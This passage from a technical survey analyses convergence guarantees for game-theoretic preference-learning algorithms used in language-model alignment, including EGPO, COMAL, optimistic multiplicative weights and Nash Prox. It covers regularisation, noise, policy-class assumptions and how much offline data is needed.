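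β = ε/(4 ln N).

The other half covers the distance between the final policy and π_β. A KL error of K changes any win rate by at most √(K/2), which adds at most √(2K) to the gap, so K must fall to ε²/8. EGPO needs about 1/(ηβ) rounds, times a logarithm, to get there. Substituting for β gives

T ≈ (4 ln N)/(ηε) × ln(8 ln N/ε²).

Up to logarithmic factors, this is the 1/ε rate that Zhou and colleagues prove for EGPO's final policy. Liu and colleagues note that the same conversion gives 1/ε² for mirror descent, whose largest step size is proportional to β. Nash-MD's bound would give 1/ε⁴.

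Reaching a gap of 0.05 with 1,000 responses requires a β of about 0.002. EGPO then takes about 2,800 rounds with the larger step size derived above, and 11 million with the theorem's step size. Mirror descent takes about three million rounds, and Nash-MD's stated bound gives about eight billion. The average of ONPO's policies reaches the same gap in 570 rounds.

Papers usually omit factors of ln N when they state rates, which is harmless for small games. For free text, however, ln N is about 1,150 for the 100-token answers considered earlier and 5,800 for 500-token answers. At 100 tokens, a gap of 0.05 requires a β of about 0.00001. Even with the larger step size, EGPO's bound is then about 700,000 rounds.

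A language model's reference policy is far from uniform, and the requirement is weaker if we only care about some rivals. For a rival that always gives a response with probability one in a million under the reference policy, ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 replaces ln N. At β = 0.001, the regularised equilibrium is guaranteed to win at least 48.6% of the time against this rival, but there is no guarantee if the response's probability is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

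### COMAL resets the reference policy

Instead of shrinking β, one can reach the Nash policy by keeping β fixed and updating the reference policy. COMAL, a method by Liu and colleagues, repeatedly solves the penalised game and makes the solution the new reference policy. It adapts the conceptual prox method, which Nemirovski described in 2004.

Let π_k be the policy after k resets and π* any Nash policy. Since π_{k+1} is proportional to π_k exp(P(y ≻ π_{k+1})/β), taking logarithms gives the exact identity

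KL(π* ‖ π_{k+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_k) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) − [P(π* ≻ π_{k+1}) − 1/2]/β.

The last bracket is never negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any policy. So each reset brings the policy closer to every Nash policy by at least KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k), whatever β is. The starting distance is finite, so these moves must shrink to zero. Liu and colleagues show that the policies then converge to a single Nash policy.

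For the cycle with the 80/10/10 initial policy, the KL divergence of the uniform policy from the initial one is 0.51. One reset at β = 0.25 reduces this to 0.46, and near the equilibrium each further reset removes about a quarter of the remaining divergence. A single reset at β = 0.025 reduces it from 0.51 to 0.015, but solving that game takes more updates.

No theorem bounds the number of resets for a general preference table, so Tiapkin and colleagues class the guarantee as asymptotic. Liu and colleagues show that approximate solutions to the inner games are enough, as long as the error after the k-th reset shrinks like 1/k⁴. The number of mirror-descent updates per reset then only has to grow like log k. They say the corresponding result for MPO requires an exact solution each time, and therefore infinitely many updates.

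Only COMAL reached the Nash policy when the algorithms were tested on a game with three responses. In this game, b beats a and c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time, so the Nash policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all cycled away from it. INPO converged, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which left a constant gap.

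However, resetting removes the fixed anchor, so nothing limits how far the policy drifts from the original model. If the preference table is wrong about strange responses, COMAL will converge to the equilibrium of that table.

### Optimistic multiplicative weights

The optimistic update behind ONPO, which game theorists call optimistic multiplicative weights, also uses a forecast of the win rates, but it needs no penalty and only one set of win rates per round. Its forecast is the previous round's win rates, whereas EGPO computes new ones for a trial policy. Near the equilibrium of the 0.75 cycle, with η = 1, the plain multiplicative update increases the KL error by about 2% per round, and the optimistic update reduces it by about 2%.

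Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that this holds beyond the example. If some Nash policy has full support, meaning it gives every response a positive probability, the final policy converges linearly to a Nash policy after an initial burn-in period. The step size η must be less than 1/(2L), where L is the largest amount by which any response's probability of beating another exceeds 0.5. For the cycle, η must be below 2.

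When there are many Nash policies, the theorem shows that the algorithm converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy. If the initial policy is uniform, this is the most evenly spread equilibrium.

The proof has to account for responses whose probability became tiny during the burn-in. A policy can look almost settled on the responses it still gives even though one of these rare responses would beat it. That response's probability then grows exponentially, but from such a small value that the policy barely changes for a long time. At η = 1, a response with probability one in a billion that beats the current policy by one percentage point needs about 2,000 rounds to become common again.

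In 2020, Wei and colleagues proved linear convergence for games with a unique equilibrium, but their burn-in bound contains exp(4 ln N/p), where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. For 1,000 equally likely responses, this is about e^27,600. Chen and colleagues replace the exponential with a polynomial and do not require a unique equilibrium. Their burn-in bound still contains N²/p⁶, which is at least N⁸ because p cannot exceed 1/N. For 1,000 responses, that is at least 10²⁴. After the burn-in, each round removes a share of the error of order p³ or less. Chen and colleagues believe that neither bound is tight.

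In their simulations with ten responses, the optimistic update converged linearly, and the penalised methods stopped at a gap set by β. But they constructed most of these games around randomly chosen equilibria, so the full-support assumption held by design in those games.

ONPO's exact update is the same algorithm, so the theorem covers it too. Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both list ONPO as having a guarantee only for the average. Zhang and colleagues added a final-policy guarantee for this same update in their conference version.

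### Every response has to tie

The full-support assumption is much stronger than it sounds. Suppose π° is a Nash policy that gives every response, and π* is any Nash policy. Two Nash policies always tie, so

Σ π°(y) [P(y ≻ π*) − 1/2] = 0.

No response beats π* more than half the time, so no bracket is positive. Every π°(y) is positive, so the sum can be zero only if every bracket is zero. Therefore, every response wins exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium.

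For a language model, "every response" includes strings of random characters. If we add one such string to the 0.75 cycle, and it always loses to A, B and C, its win rate against the equilibrium is 0 and the assumption fails. In a game without ties, the Nash policy gives positive probability only to responses in the Smith set, so full support would require the Smith set to contain every possible response.

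Bradley-Terry preferences also violate the assumption unless all rewards are equal, because the Nash policy puts probability only on the responses with the highest reward. So the theorem excludes the setting in which DPO has its guarantees.

COMAL's theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild, and it is weaker than assuming that the log-ratios stay bounded throughout training. But a standard language model gives every string positive probability, so the assumption again requires even nonsense to be preferred to the Nash policy's responses half the time.

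The algorithms may converge even without the full-support equilibrium that the theorems assume. For example, if A and B are the only responses and A beats B 75% of the time, the only Nash policy always answers A, so no equilibrium has full support. Each optimistic update still multiplies the odds in favour of A by about exp(η/4), and the gap converges to zero at a linear rate. The full-support condition therefore looks more like a limitation of the current proofs than of the algorithms, but nobody has yet proved a comparable rate without it for general preference tables.

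### Convergence can be arbitrarily slow

For some algorithms, no better proof can rule out slow convergence of the final policy. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Cai, Farina and colleagues, who showed that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of algorithms that includes optimistic multiplicative weights. For any number of rounds, there is a game with just two options per player in which the final policy of such an algorithm is still far from equilibrium.

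This is consistent with linear convergence. In any one game, the error may eventually shrink by a constant factor per round, but no single burn-in length and factor work for every game.

The two players in the slow games have different roles, but we can turn any such game into a symmetric preference game with four responses, each specifying one choice for the row player and one for the column player. To compare two responses, we play each one's row choice against the other's column choice and set the win probability to 1/2 plus half the difference between the two row payoffs. A response's win rate is then the sum of a term for its row choice and a term for its column choice. From a uniform start, the optimistic update therefore splits into the updates of the two original players, so convergence is slow in the preference game too.

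The cause is that optimistic multiplicative weights adds up all past win rates with equal weight, so a response that did badly for 10,000 rounds may need a similar number of good rounds to recover. The KL penalty makes older win rates count less. In EGPO, a win rate from k rounds ago counts only (1 − ηβ)^k as much as the latest one.

EGPO's 1/ε bound therefore holds for every preference table with N responses, including those where convergence is slow. Chen and colleagues' comparison of algorithms ranks the linear rate of optimistic multiplicative weights above it, but the constants in that rate depend on the particular table. If the table is unknown, we can use only EGPO's bound to work out in advance how long to train.

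### The rates side by side

All rows assume exact win rates and a tabular policy. T is the number of rounds, N the number of responses and ε the target duality gap. Convergence rates to the regularised equilibrium are for the KL error, except INPO's original rate, which may be for the penalised gap.

| Algorithm | Target | Iterate | Rate | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Nash policy | Average | Gap of order 1/√T | None |
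| ONPO | Nash policy | Average | Gap of order 1/T | η at most 1/2 |
| Nash-MD | Regularised equilibrium | Final | 8/(β²(T+1)) | Shrinking step size |
| INPO, original analysis | Regularised equilibrium | Final | Order 1/T | Policies stay close to the reference policy |
| INPO update, Liu and colleagues' analysis | Regularised equilibrium | Final | (1 − ηβ/2)^T | η at most β/(β² + 0.5) |
| MPO | Regularised equilibrium | Final | (1/(1 + ηβ))^T | Small step size |
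| EGPO | Regularised equilibrium | Final | (1 − ηβ)^T | η at most 1/(β + 2N + 1) as stated |
| EGPO with β = ε/(4 ln N) | Nash policy | Final | About (ln N)/(ηε) rounds, times a logarithm | Uniform reference policy; same limit on η |
| COMAL | Nash policy | Final | Converges, no rate | A Nash policy that covers every response |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Nash policy | Final | Linear after a burn-in; constants depend on the game | A Nash policy that covers every response; η below 1/(2L) |

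## Do the rates survive neural networks and noisy gradients?

The final-policy rates assume exact win rates and a tabular policy. Real training estimates win rates from votes and updates a network's parameters, and each update changes the probabilities of many responses at once. Many methods also define each new policy as the solution of an optimisation problem that training only approximates.

### Nested optimisation

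SPPO and INPO state each update as a regression, and their theorems assume that the algorithm finds the exact minimum before the next round begins. In practice, training takes only a few gradient steps per round. Zhou and colleagues call this nested optimisation and point out that the errors accumulate. In the penalised game, an error in a log-probability is multiplied by 1 − ηβ each round, so it shrinks slowly when ηβ is small. If every round adds an error of δ in the same direction, the total approaches δ/(ηβ), or 50δ at η = 0.2 and β = 0.1, even before we count its effect on the win rates.

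EGPO avoids the inner problem. To see how, give a tabular policy one parameter θ(y) per response, called a logit, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). The mirror-descent step against an opponent μ then becomes

θ_new(y) = θ(y) − ηβ u(y), where u(y) = θ(y) − θ_ref(y) − P(y ≻ μ)/β.

Now draw two responses y and y′ independently from a fixed distribution s and consider the loss

E[(u(y) − u(y′))²].

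This is an online version of the loss in IPO (identity preference optimisation), with an opponent that changes during training. Its gradient with respect to θ(y) is 4s(y)(u(y) − ū), where ū is the average of u under s. If s is uniform over N responses, a gradient step of length ηβN/4 subtracts ηβu(y) from each logit θ(y) and adds the same constant to each. Normalising the probabilities cancels the constant, so the update is exactly the mirror-descent step.

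Each EGPO round takes two such gradient steps from the same starting point, one against the current policy and one against the trial policy. Zhou and colleagues also show that single votes can replace the win rates without changing the average gradient. The same loss reproduces mirror descent and Nash-MD with different opponents.

This argument depends on uniform sampling, because otherwise each logit moves in proportion to s(y). If the pairs come from the current policy, the logit of a response with probability one in a million moves a thousand times more slowly than that of a response with probability one in a thousand. In Zhou and colleagues' tabular simulations with exact gradients, the version that samples from the current policy did not converge linearly.

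But uniform sampling is useless for text, because nearly all of the roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead ran their language-model experiments by sampling from the current policy at a temperature of 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely. This flattens the distribution but leaves it far from uniform, so the theorem does not cover the method they ran. The derivation also gives each response its own logit, and they leave neural networks to future work.

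### What noise does to EGPO

Zhou and colleagues model noise by adding an independent error with mean zero and variance of at most about σ² to each win rate. EGPO then keeps its linear rate but stops short of the equilibrium:

E KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π_β ‖ π_0) + 4σ² ln(3N)/β.

For the KL divergence in the other direction, the last term is 8σ² ln(3N)/(ηβ²), which is the order they quote when they compare algorithms.

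These floors are high. If one vote estimates each response's win rate, σ² is 1/4. With ten responses and β = 0.1, the floor in the displayed bound is 34, which makes the bound useless. Lowering the floor to 0.01 takes about 3,400 votes per response at every update.

The floor of order σ²/(ηβ²) rises as the step size shrinks, although small steps normally help to average out noise. At least part of this comes from the proof, which bounds the product of the noise and the change in policy by half the sum of their squares. If we instead weight the two squares according to η, the floor in the displayed bound becomes 8ησ² ln(3N)/β. With η = 0.01 and one vote per response, this lowers the floor from 34 to 0.68. A gradually shrinking step size removes the floor altogether, but smaller steps slow convergence because the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per round.

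The theorem still requires an estimate for every response at every update, so each update needs at least N votes. Noise also does more harm when β is small, and EGPO needs a small β to approach the unpenalised Nash policy. Zhou and colleagues prove their 1/ε rate for the unpenalised game only when updates are exact.

### Online IPO as self-play

Tiapkin and colleagues analyse a method that needs only samples from the current policy. It draws two responses, y and y′, and asks for one vote p, which is 1 if y wins and 0 if y′ wins. Let

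Δ = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) and A = p − 1/2 − βΔ.

The self-play policy gradient moves the parameters along A times the gradient of log π(y) − log π(y′). A is positive when y's winning margin over y′ exceeds the KL penalty, and the update then makes y more likely relative to y′.

Online IPO minimises (Δ − (p − 1/2)/β)² on the same samples. Differentiating the square gives −2A/β times the gradient of log π(y) − log π(y′), so a descent step is the same update up to a constant factor. In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues showed that the two methods agree on average. Tiapkin and colleagues observe that the methods agree on every sample, except where large values of A are clipped, so their convergence theorems apply to both methods.

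The difficulty is that the penalised payoff is a convex problem in the probabilities but usually not in a network's parameters. Gradient descent could stall on a flat stretch far from equilibrium. To exclude this, the theorems assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Let S be half the penalised duality gap, and let g be the gradient of the policy's loss against a frozen copy of itself. The condition is

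‖g‖² ≥ 2mS for some m > 0.

The slope must be steep wherever the policy is far from equilibrium, so the only flat places are equilibria. For a fixed, smooth objective, this condition guarantees linear convergence even without convexity.

### A target that moves

In self-play, the objective changes with every update because the policy is also its own opponent. A step of size η improves the policy against the old opponent by about η‖g‖², but it also shifts the value of the best reply, relative to which S is measured.

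The resulting loss is at most half the product of two distances. One is how far the policy moved, which is at most ηG‖g‖, where G limits how quickly probabilities respond to the parameters. The other is the distance from the policy to its best reply, which is at most √(2S/β). By the PL condition, √(2S) is at most ‖g‖/√m. For small steps, the loss is therefore at most about

(G / (2√(βm))) · η‖g‖².

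If βm ≥ G², this is no more than half of the improvement. That is the condition in the theorem of Tiapkin and colleagues. With exact gradients and a small enough step size, it gives

S_t ≤ (1 − ηm/2)^t S_0,

plus an error term if the PL condition holds only approximately.

The condition rules out typical settings such as β = 0.1 even in an easy case, where a tabular policy covers an even number N of responses that all tie and are equally likely under the reference policy. A direct calculation shows that m is at most β/N and G² is at least 1/N, so the condition requires β ≥ 1. At β = 1, the regularised equilibrium can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Rare responses make the condition harder to meet, because the gradient on a logit is proportional to the response's probability.

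Tiapkin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method needs this condition or only their proof does. At small β, they sometimes saw S rise during training. For tabular policies, though, a calculation like the one for mirror descent shows that the win-rate terms cancel near the equilibrium, so the method is locally stable at any β if the steps are small enough.

### Why the batches have to grow

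The moving target also makes noisy gradients harder to handle. On a fixed objective, noise ξ adds about η²‖ξ‖² to the error at each step, while progress is proportional to η, so shrinking the step size makes the noise negligible. In the self-play bound, the shift in the best reply adds another error term proportional to η‖ξ‖². This term shrinks no faster than the progress does, so a smaller step size cannot remove the error floor.

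Tiapkin and colleagues remove it by averaging over a batch that grows in proportion to the round number t. The error then falls like 1/t, but the total number of comparisons grows like t². For a tabular policy and a single prompt, reaching error ε takes about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

They consider the growing batches intrinsic to the problem, which may be too pessimistic. To first order, zero-mean noise should raise the best reply's value as often as it lowers it, but the proof bounds only the size of each shift and so cannot use this cancellation.

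### A second anchor removes the condition on β

To allow a small β, Tiapkin and colleagues put self-play inside an outer loop, using a technique from the 1970s called the proximal point method. In outer round k, both players pay the usual penalty β for leaving the reference policy and a second penalty β′ for leaving the latest outer policy π_k. The two penalties are equivalent to a single one of weight λ = β + β′ towards the policy proportional to

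π_ref(y)^(β/λ) π_k(y)^(β′/λ).

The inner game therefore has the same form as before, with λ in place of β. A large enough β′ ensures that λm ≥ G², however small β is. Self-play finds an approximate solution to this game, which becomes π_{k+1}.

The second penalty doesn't change the final target. Once the outer policy stops changing, that penalty is zero at the solution, so the solution must be the regularised equilibrium for the original β. COMAL instead replaces the reference policy, so it approaches the unpenalised Nash policy.

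If the inner games are solved exactly, the outer error K_k = KL(π_β ‖ π_k) satisfies

(β + β′) K_{k+1} ≤ β′ K_k.

With β = 0.1 and β′ = 0.9, each outer round removes at least 10% of the error, so 44 rounds are enough to reduce it a hundredfold. A larger β′ makes each inner game easier but requires more outer rounds. When the inner solutions are inexact, the guaranteed progress per round is roughly halved and the error bound cannot fall below 2r/β², where r is the squared size of the gradient that remains. At β = 0.1 this limit is 200r, so the inner games need accurate solutions.

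For any β up to 1, the combined method uses the same order of updates and comparisons as plain self-play does when plain self-play's condition on β holds. These orders describe only the dependence on ε and omit constants that depend on β and the reference policy.

### Which policy classes qualify?

Tiapkin and colleagues show that two kinds of policy satisfy the assumptions. The first is a tabular policy for a single prompt, corrected after each step so that it stays where the PL condition holds. The second covers many prompts and requires a "Fisher-nondegenerate" parameterisation, in which every direction in parameter space changes the response probabilities by at least some minimum amount. The gradients of its log-probabilities must also be able to approximate how much better each response is than average.

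For this second class, the guarantee weakens to about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons. The log-ratios of rare responses can be very large, so the method has to clip them, and clip less as the target error falls. The better rates return if 1/p has a finite average over prompts, where p is the probability of the rarest response under the reference policy. For 100-token answers, that average is at least 10⁵⁰⁰, so the bound would be useless in practice.

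Language models generally fall outside both classes. For example, Tiapkin and colleagues' own language-model experiments use LoRA, an efficient way to fine-tune a large model by training the product of two small matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other changes the parameters but not the policy, which violates the nondegeneracy condition.

Even a policy class that qualifies may not contain the best reply to each policy. The PL condition then holds only up to an error ε_PL, and with exact gradients the bound on S cannot fall below 3ε_PL/(2m). More updates or votes do not lower this limit, and a smaller m raises it. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network with no bound on ε_PL.

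### From the proximal method to Nash Prox

The practical version, Nash Prox, differs from the method in the theorem. The analysed method holds the second anchor fixed while self-play solves the inner game, and then replaces it with the result. Nash Prox instead moves the anchor after every gradient step:

θ_anchor ← (1 − κ) θ_anchor + κθ,

where θ stands for the parameters of the policy in training. A κ of 0.01 corresponds to about 100 gradient steps per outer round. Tiapkin and colleagues also found it useful to reduce κ during training.

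For a tabular policy, averaging logits gives a weighted geometric mean of past policies. Averaging the parameters of a network has no such simple interpretation, and the theorem covers neither form of moving anchor. The practical loss also omits the clipping that the analysis uses to control noise. (For how Nash Prox and EGPO perform, see "Do language-model experiments bear the theory out?")

### One noisy comparison per round

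Theorists now know almost exactly how much a single vote per round slows the convergence of the final policy in matrix games, where each player chooses from N listed options and no neural network is involved. Here the duality gap refers to the two players' current policies together, and the algorithm must keep it small at every late round.

This requirement makes exploration difficult. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with three responses in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*. The first response always beats the second and ties with the third, while the second beats the third by a tiny margin. The algorithm can find the third response's weakness only by comparing it with the second, which is a bad response to give because the first always beats it. An algorithm that discards the second response early can never measure the weakness of the third.

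If each player sees only its own choice and the outcome, the final policy cannot converge as fast as the average policy. According to Hait and colleagues, Fiegel and colleagues showed that the final policy's best possible rate after t rounds is t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability, compared with t^(−1/2) for the average. In preference learning, however, the system generates both responses, so it has access to both. Hait and colleagues prove that this is enough for the final policy to reach the t^(−1/2) rate with high probability.

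Their bound grows quickly with N. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, reduces this dependence to the lowest possible order. The last column below gives the number of comparisons for N = 1,000 and a win-rate gap of 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Sees both responses? | Gap after t comparisons | Comparisons needed |
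|---|---|---|---|
| Fiegel and colleagues, with N-dependence derived by Zhang | No | N² t^(−1/4) | 10²⁸ |
| Hait and colleagues | Yes | N² t^(−1/2) | 10¹⁴ |
| Zhang | Yes | N^(1/2) t^(−1/2) | 10⁵ |

No algorithm can improve on Zhang's rate by more than logarithmic factors. The lower bound comes from games in which the opponent's choice makes no difference. Finding a good option is then like testing N slot machines, where detecting an advantage of ε takes about 1/ε² trials per machine.

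The omitted constants are large. With three responses and 95% confidence, Zhang's parameter settings imply at least 8.7 million comparisons in the first phase alone. That phase only reduces the guaranteed gap from 1, its maximum, to 0.5.

Neither algorithm is easy to apply to language models. Hait and colleagues' method repeatedly solves an estimated game over all N options. Zhang's method needs only simple updates, but the policy it plays is a running average of other policies. That average is easy to compute when each policy is a list of N probabilities, but not when it is a neural network. The lower bound also grows in proportion to N, so a method for free text has to assume some structure that makes votes on one response informative about others.

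## How much logged preference data is enough to find an equilibrium?

An algorithm that can collect new preference labels can measure any win rate that is still uncertain. With a fixed dataset, it has to find an equilibrium from the labels it already has. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, χ² preference optimisation can match any policy that the data cover well, but no method can do this for general preferences.

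### Two preference tables that fit the same votes

Huang and colleagues prove the impossibility with one prompt and four responses, called W, X, Y and Z here. W, X and Y tie with one another, and there are two possibilities for how Z compares with them.

| Opponent | Z's win rate under table 1 | Z's win rate under table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 100% |
| X | 100% | 50% |
| Y | 0% | 100% |

The reference policy gives W half the time and X half the time, so every vote in the log is a coin flip under both tables. "Always W" is a Nash policy under table 1, where W ties with everything, and "always X" is one under table 2, where X ties with everything. Both policies have a concentrability of only 2. But no algorithm can determine from the log which table is correct, however many votes it contains, even if these two tables are the only possibilities.

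By the theorem, any algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 under one of the tables, or 1/16 on the win-rate scale. The exact limit for this example is higher. Suppose a policy gives W or Y with total probability s. Under table 2, Z's win rate against the policy exceeds one half by a margin of s/2. Under table 1, the margins of Z and Y over the policy add up to at least (1 − 2s)/2, so one of them is at least (1 − 2s)/4. The larger of s/2 and (1 − 2s)/4 is smallest at s = 1/4, where both equal 1/8. So some opponent wins at least 62.5% of the time under one of the tables, which is a duality gap of 0.25. A policy that gives X half the time and Y and Z a quarter each achieves exactly this limit.

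Bradley-Terry preferences rule out such an example. If W and X tie, they have the same reward, so they do equally well against Z whatever Z's reward is, and it doesn't matter which one the algorithm picks. With general preferences, we can't infer from a tie between two responses how either does against a third. To recognise a Nash policy, we need to know how it does against possible challengers, including responses it never produces.

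### Covering every challenge to the equilibrium

The result adapts an earlier one for two-player games with several steps. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) gives a one-step example with two options per player. The row player receives the payoff in the table, and the column player tries to minimise it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
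| Row 2 | not in the data (0 or 1) | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is row 1 against column 1 if the missing payoff is 0, and row 2 against column 2 if it is 1. No algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25 in both cases. The two players have different roles in this game, but players in a preference game must be interchangeable, so Huang and colleagues needed a new construction.

In both cases, the missing entry is one where only one player deviates from the equilibrium. Cui and Du show that the dataset must cover every pair in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything, a condition they call unilateral concentration. Leaving out one deviation can make learning impossible, as the example shows.

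Unilateral concentrability measures how well the data meet this condition. For a preference game with data from the reference policy and a Nash policy π*, it is

C_uni = max over π, y and y′ of π(y) π*(y′) / (π_ref(y) π_ref(y′)).

In the 0.75 cycle with the 80/10/10 reference policy, the largest ratio is 10 for a challenger and 3.3 for the Nash policy, so C_uni is their product, about 33. The coefficient would be about 11 if the data had to cover only the Nash policy against itself, and 100 if it had to cover every pair of policies. In the four-response example, C_uni is infinite because Z never appears.

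Cui and Du also give an algorithm that works whenever C_uni is finite. For a single prompt with N responses, its duality gap after n comparisons is of order N√(C_uni/n), up to logarithmic factors. They leave open whether the factor N is necessary.

### Assuming the least favourable table

A factor of N is far too large for free text. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) replace it with the logarithm of the number of candidate preference functions. They assume that the known set of candidates includes the true function. Their algorithm keeps every candidate that fits the logged preferences about as well as the best one. It then scores each policy by its lowest penalised payoff against any opponent under any remaining candidate, and returns the policy with the highest score.

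A short argument shows why only deviations from the equilibrium matter. Let π̂ be the policy returned, and suppose the true preference function P is still among the candidates. The score of π̂ can then only understate its true worst-case payoff. It is also at least as high as the score of the regularised equilibrium π_β. The score of π_β comes from some opponent ν and some candidate Q, and under the true preferences π_β has a penalised payoff of at least 1/2 against ν. The payoff of π̂ against any opponent is therefore at least

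1/2 − [P(π_β ≻ ν) − Q(π_β ≻ ν)].

The penalties cancel, leaving only the error in the equilibrium's estimated win rate against a challenger. Errors in π̂'s estimated win rates against other policies do no harm because the algorithm already uses pessimistic estimates of those rates.

With n comparisons, M candidate functions and a failure probability of δ, the theorem bounds the shortfall below 1/2 by

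4 √( 2 C log(M/δ) / n ).

C compares a candidate's squared error on the pair (π_β, ν) with its average squared error on the data. For the cycle at β = 0.025, C is at most about 24. With 100 possible values for each of the three win rates, there are a million candidate tables. The bound then requires about five million comparisons to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, though much of that number comes from loose constants.

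Ye and colleagues doubt that language-model data can meet the coverage condition. They cite an earlier report in which the average probability ratio between the trained and initial models exceeded exp(25), about 72 billion, during training. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models of different sizes, which implies an average probability ratio of at least 10¹⁹⁸. They conclude that learning the optimal policy from a fixed dataset is unlikely to work and turn to collecting new votes.

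However, C depends on the preference functions as well as the probabilities. If candidate preference functions can differ on a rare response only when they also differ on common ones, C can be moderate even when the probability ratio is very large. The theorem does not show whether neural preference models generalise this way, so that has to be tested empirically. The algorithm is also impractical for neural networks, because it has to search over all plausible preference functions for every policy it evaluates.

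### Iterative χ² preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues avoid that search by extending χPO to general preferences. Their method first fits a single preference function to the votes by least squares, then runs self-play against the fitted function. In each round, it draws an opponent's response from the current policy, uses the fitted win rates against that response as rewards, and updates the policy by regression on pairs of responses from the reference policy. These pairs need no further votes.

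The regression is inspired by REBEL, a 2024 algorithm by Gao and colleagues that fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards. Iterative χPO changes the logarithm in the same way as χPO. With this change, the intended update keeps π/π_ref below about 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1. A KL penalty alone would allow a ratio of 22,000 at the same β.

The guarantee covers the mixture of all T policies, which would all have to be stored. With n votes and m unlabelled pairs, its duality gap is at most of order

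u(C) + C ( V log|Π| / √m + log(|Π||L|) / √n )

for every C ≥ 1. Here |Π| and |L| are the numbers of candidate policies and preference functions, and V limits the size of the quantities in the regression. The term u(C) is the advantage of the best challenger overall over the best challenger whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C.

If the reference policy produces gibberish once in a billion tries, unilateral concentrability is at least a billion. But if the gibberish always loses, it is never the best challenger, so u(C) can be zero at a modest C. This local coverage condition is therefore much weaker than unilateral concentration, because it requires only that some covered challenger does nearly as well as the best one against the policy the algorithm returns. In the four-response example, the reference policy never gives Z, so Z lies outside the covered set however large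 C is. The bound is therefore not useful in that example, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

The fitted win rate of a covered challenger against the policy π_t can be wrong by about √(C · D(π_t)) times the average error on the data, where D is the χ² divergence from the reference policy. The χ² penalty absorbs this error, as in the proof for χPO under Bradley-Terry, so the returned policy's own coverage doesn't appear in the bound.

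Nobody can check the local coverage condition from the log, because the log doesn't show how uncovered challengers would perform. The theorem also requires the policy class to contain the exact update from every policy in the class, for every candidate preference function.

### How can covering the reference policy be enough?

A theorem in Wu and colleagues' work on greedy sampling seems to contradict the impossibility result. Their method fits a preference function to the votes by maximum likelihood and returns the regularised equilibrium of the fitted game, without using pessimism. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs to reach a shortfall of ε is proportional to 1/ε rather than 1/ε², and they describe the condition on the data as single-policy coverage.

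The single policy that the data must cover is the reference policy, not the equilibrium, and the shortfall includes the KL penalties. The penalty keeps every candidate equilibrium and every best reply within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy, so data that cover the reference policy also cover these policies, up to a constant factor. Unilateral coverage therefore holds, with a coefficient of at most exp(2/β).

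In the four-response example, suppose the reference policy gives Z once in a million tries. An opponent that always answers Z beats the reference policy 75% of the time under either table, so the plain duality gap is 0.5. But at β = 0.1 that opponent incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), about 1.4, which is larger than any possible win rate. The best penalised reply gives Z only slightly more often than the reference policy does, and gains only about one millionth. The reference policy is therefore close to optimal in the penalised game under both tables, and we can know this without any data about Z.

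The penalised guarantee becomes expensive as β falls. With data from the reference policy, Wu and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons is

(8/β) ( e^(2/β) + (4/β²) e^(8/β) ) log(M/δ) / ε.

We can compare this result with the pessimistic method's bound. The proof of that bound requires coverage only for the equilibrium and a penalised best reply to it, so we can set C to exp(2/β). The numbers below are for a shortfall of 0.01 and omit the factor log(M/δ), which appears in both bounds.

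| β | Pessimistic method (1/ε² rate) | Wu and colleagues (1/ε rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 million | 9.5 million |
| 0.5 | 17 million | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁴¹ |

The 1/ε bound is smaller than the other only when the shortfall is below 0.0025 at β = 1, or below about 10⁻²⁹ at β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues' method is much easier to run because it doesn't search for the least favourable preference function. But at the values of β that people use, its theorem doesn't show that it needs less data.

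### Why the error shrinks like 1/n

The exponential constants may make the faster rate useless in practice. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove a rate of 1/n with a different argument that separates the effect of the penalty from that of coverage. Their method also skips pessimism. It fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the penalised game for the fitted payoffs.

The faster rate comes from the curvature of the KL penalty. Against a fixed opponent, a policy's KL-penalised payoff is lower than the best reply's by exactly β times the policy's KL divergence from that reply. If the win rates are wrong by a small amount e, the best reply's log-probabilities are wrong by about e/β, and the KL divergence is of order (e/β)². The payoff gap is therefore proportional to e², and since e typically shrinks like 1/√n, the gap shrinks like 1/n.

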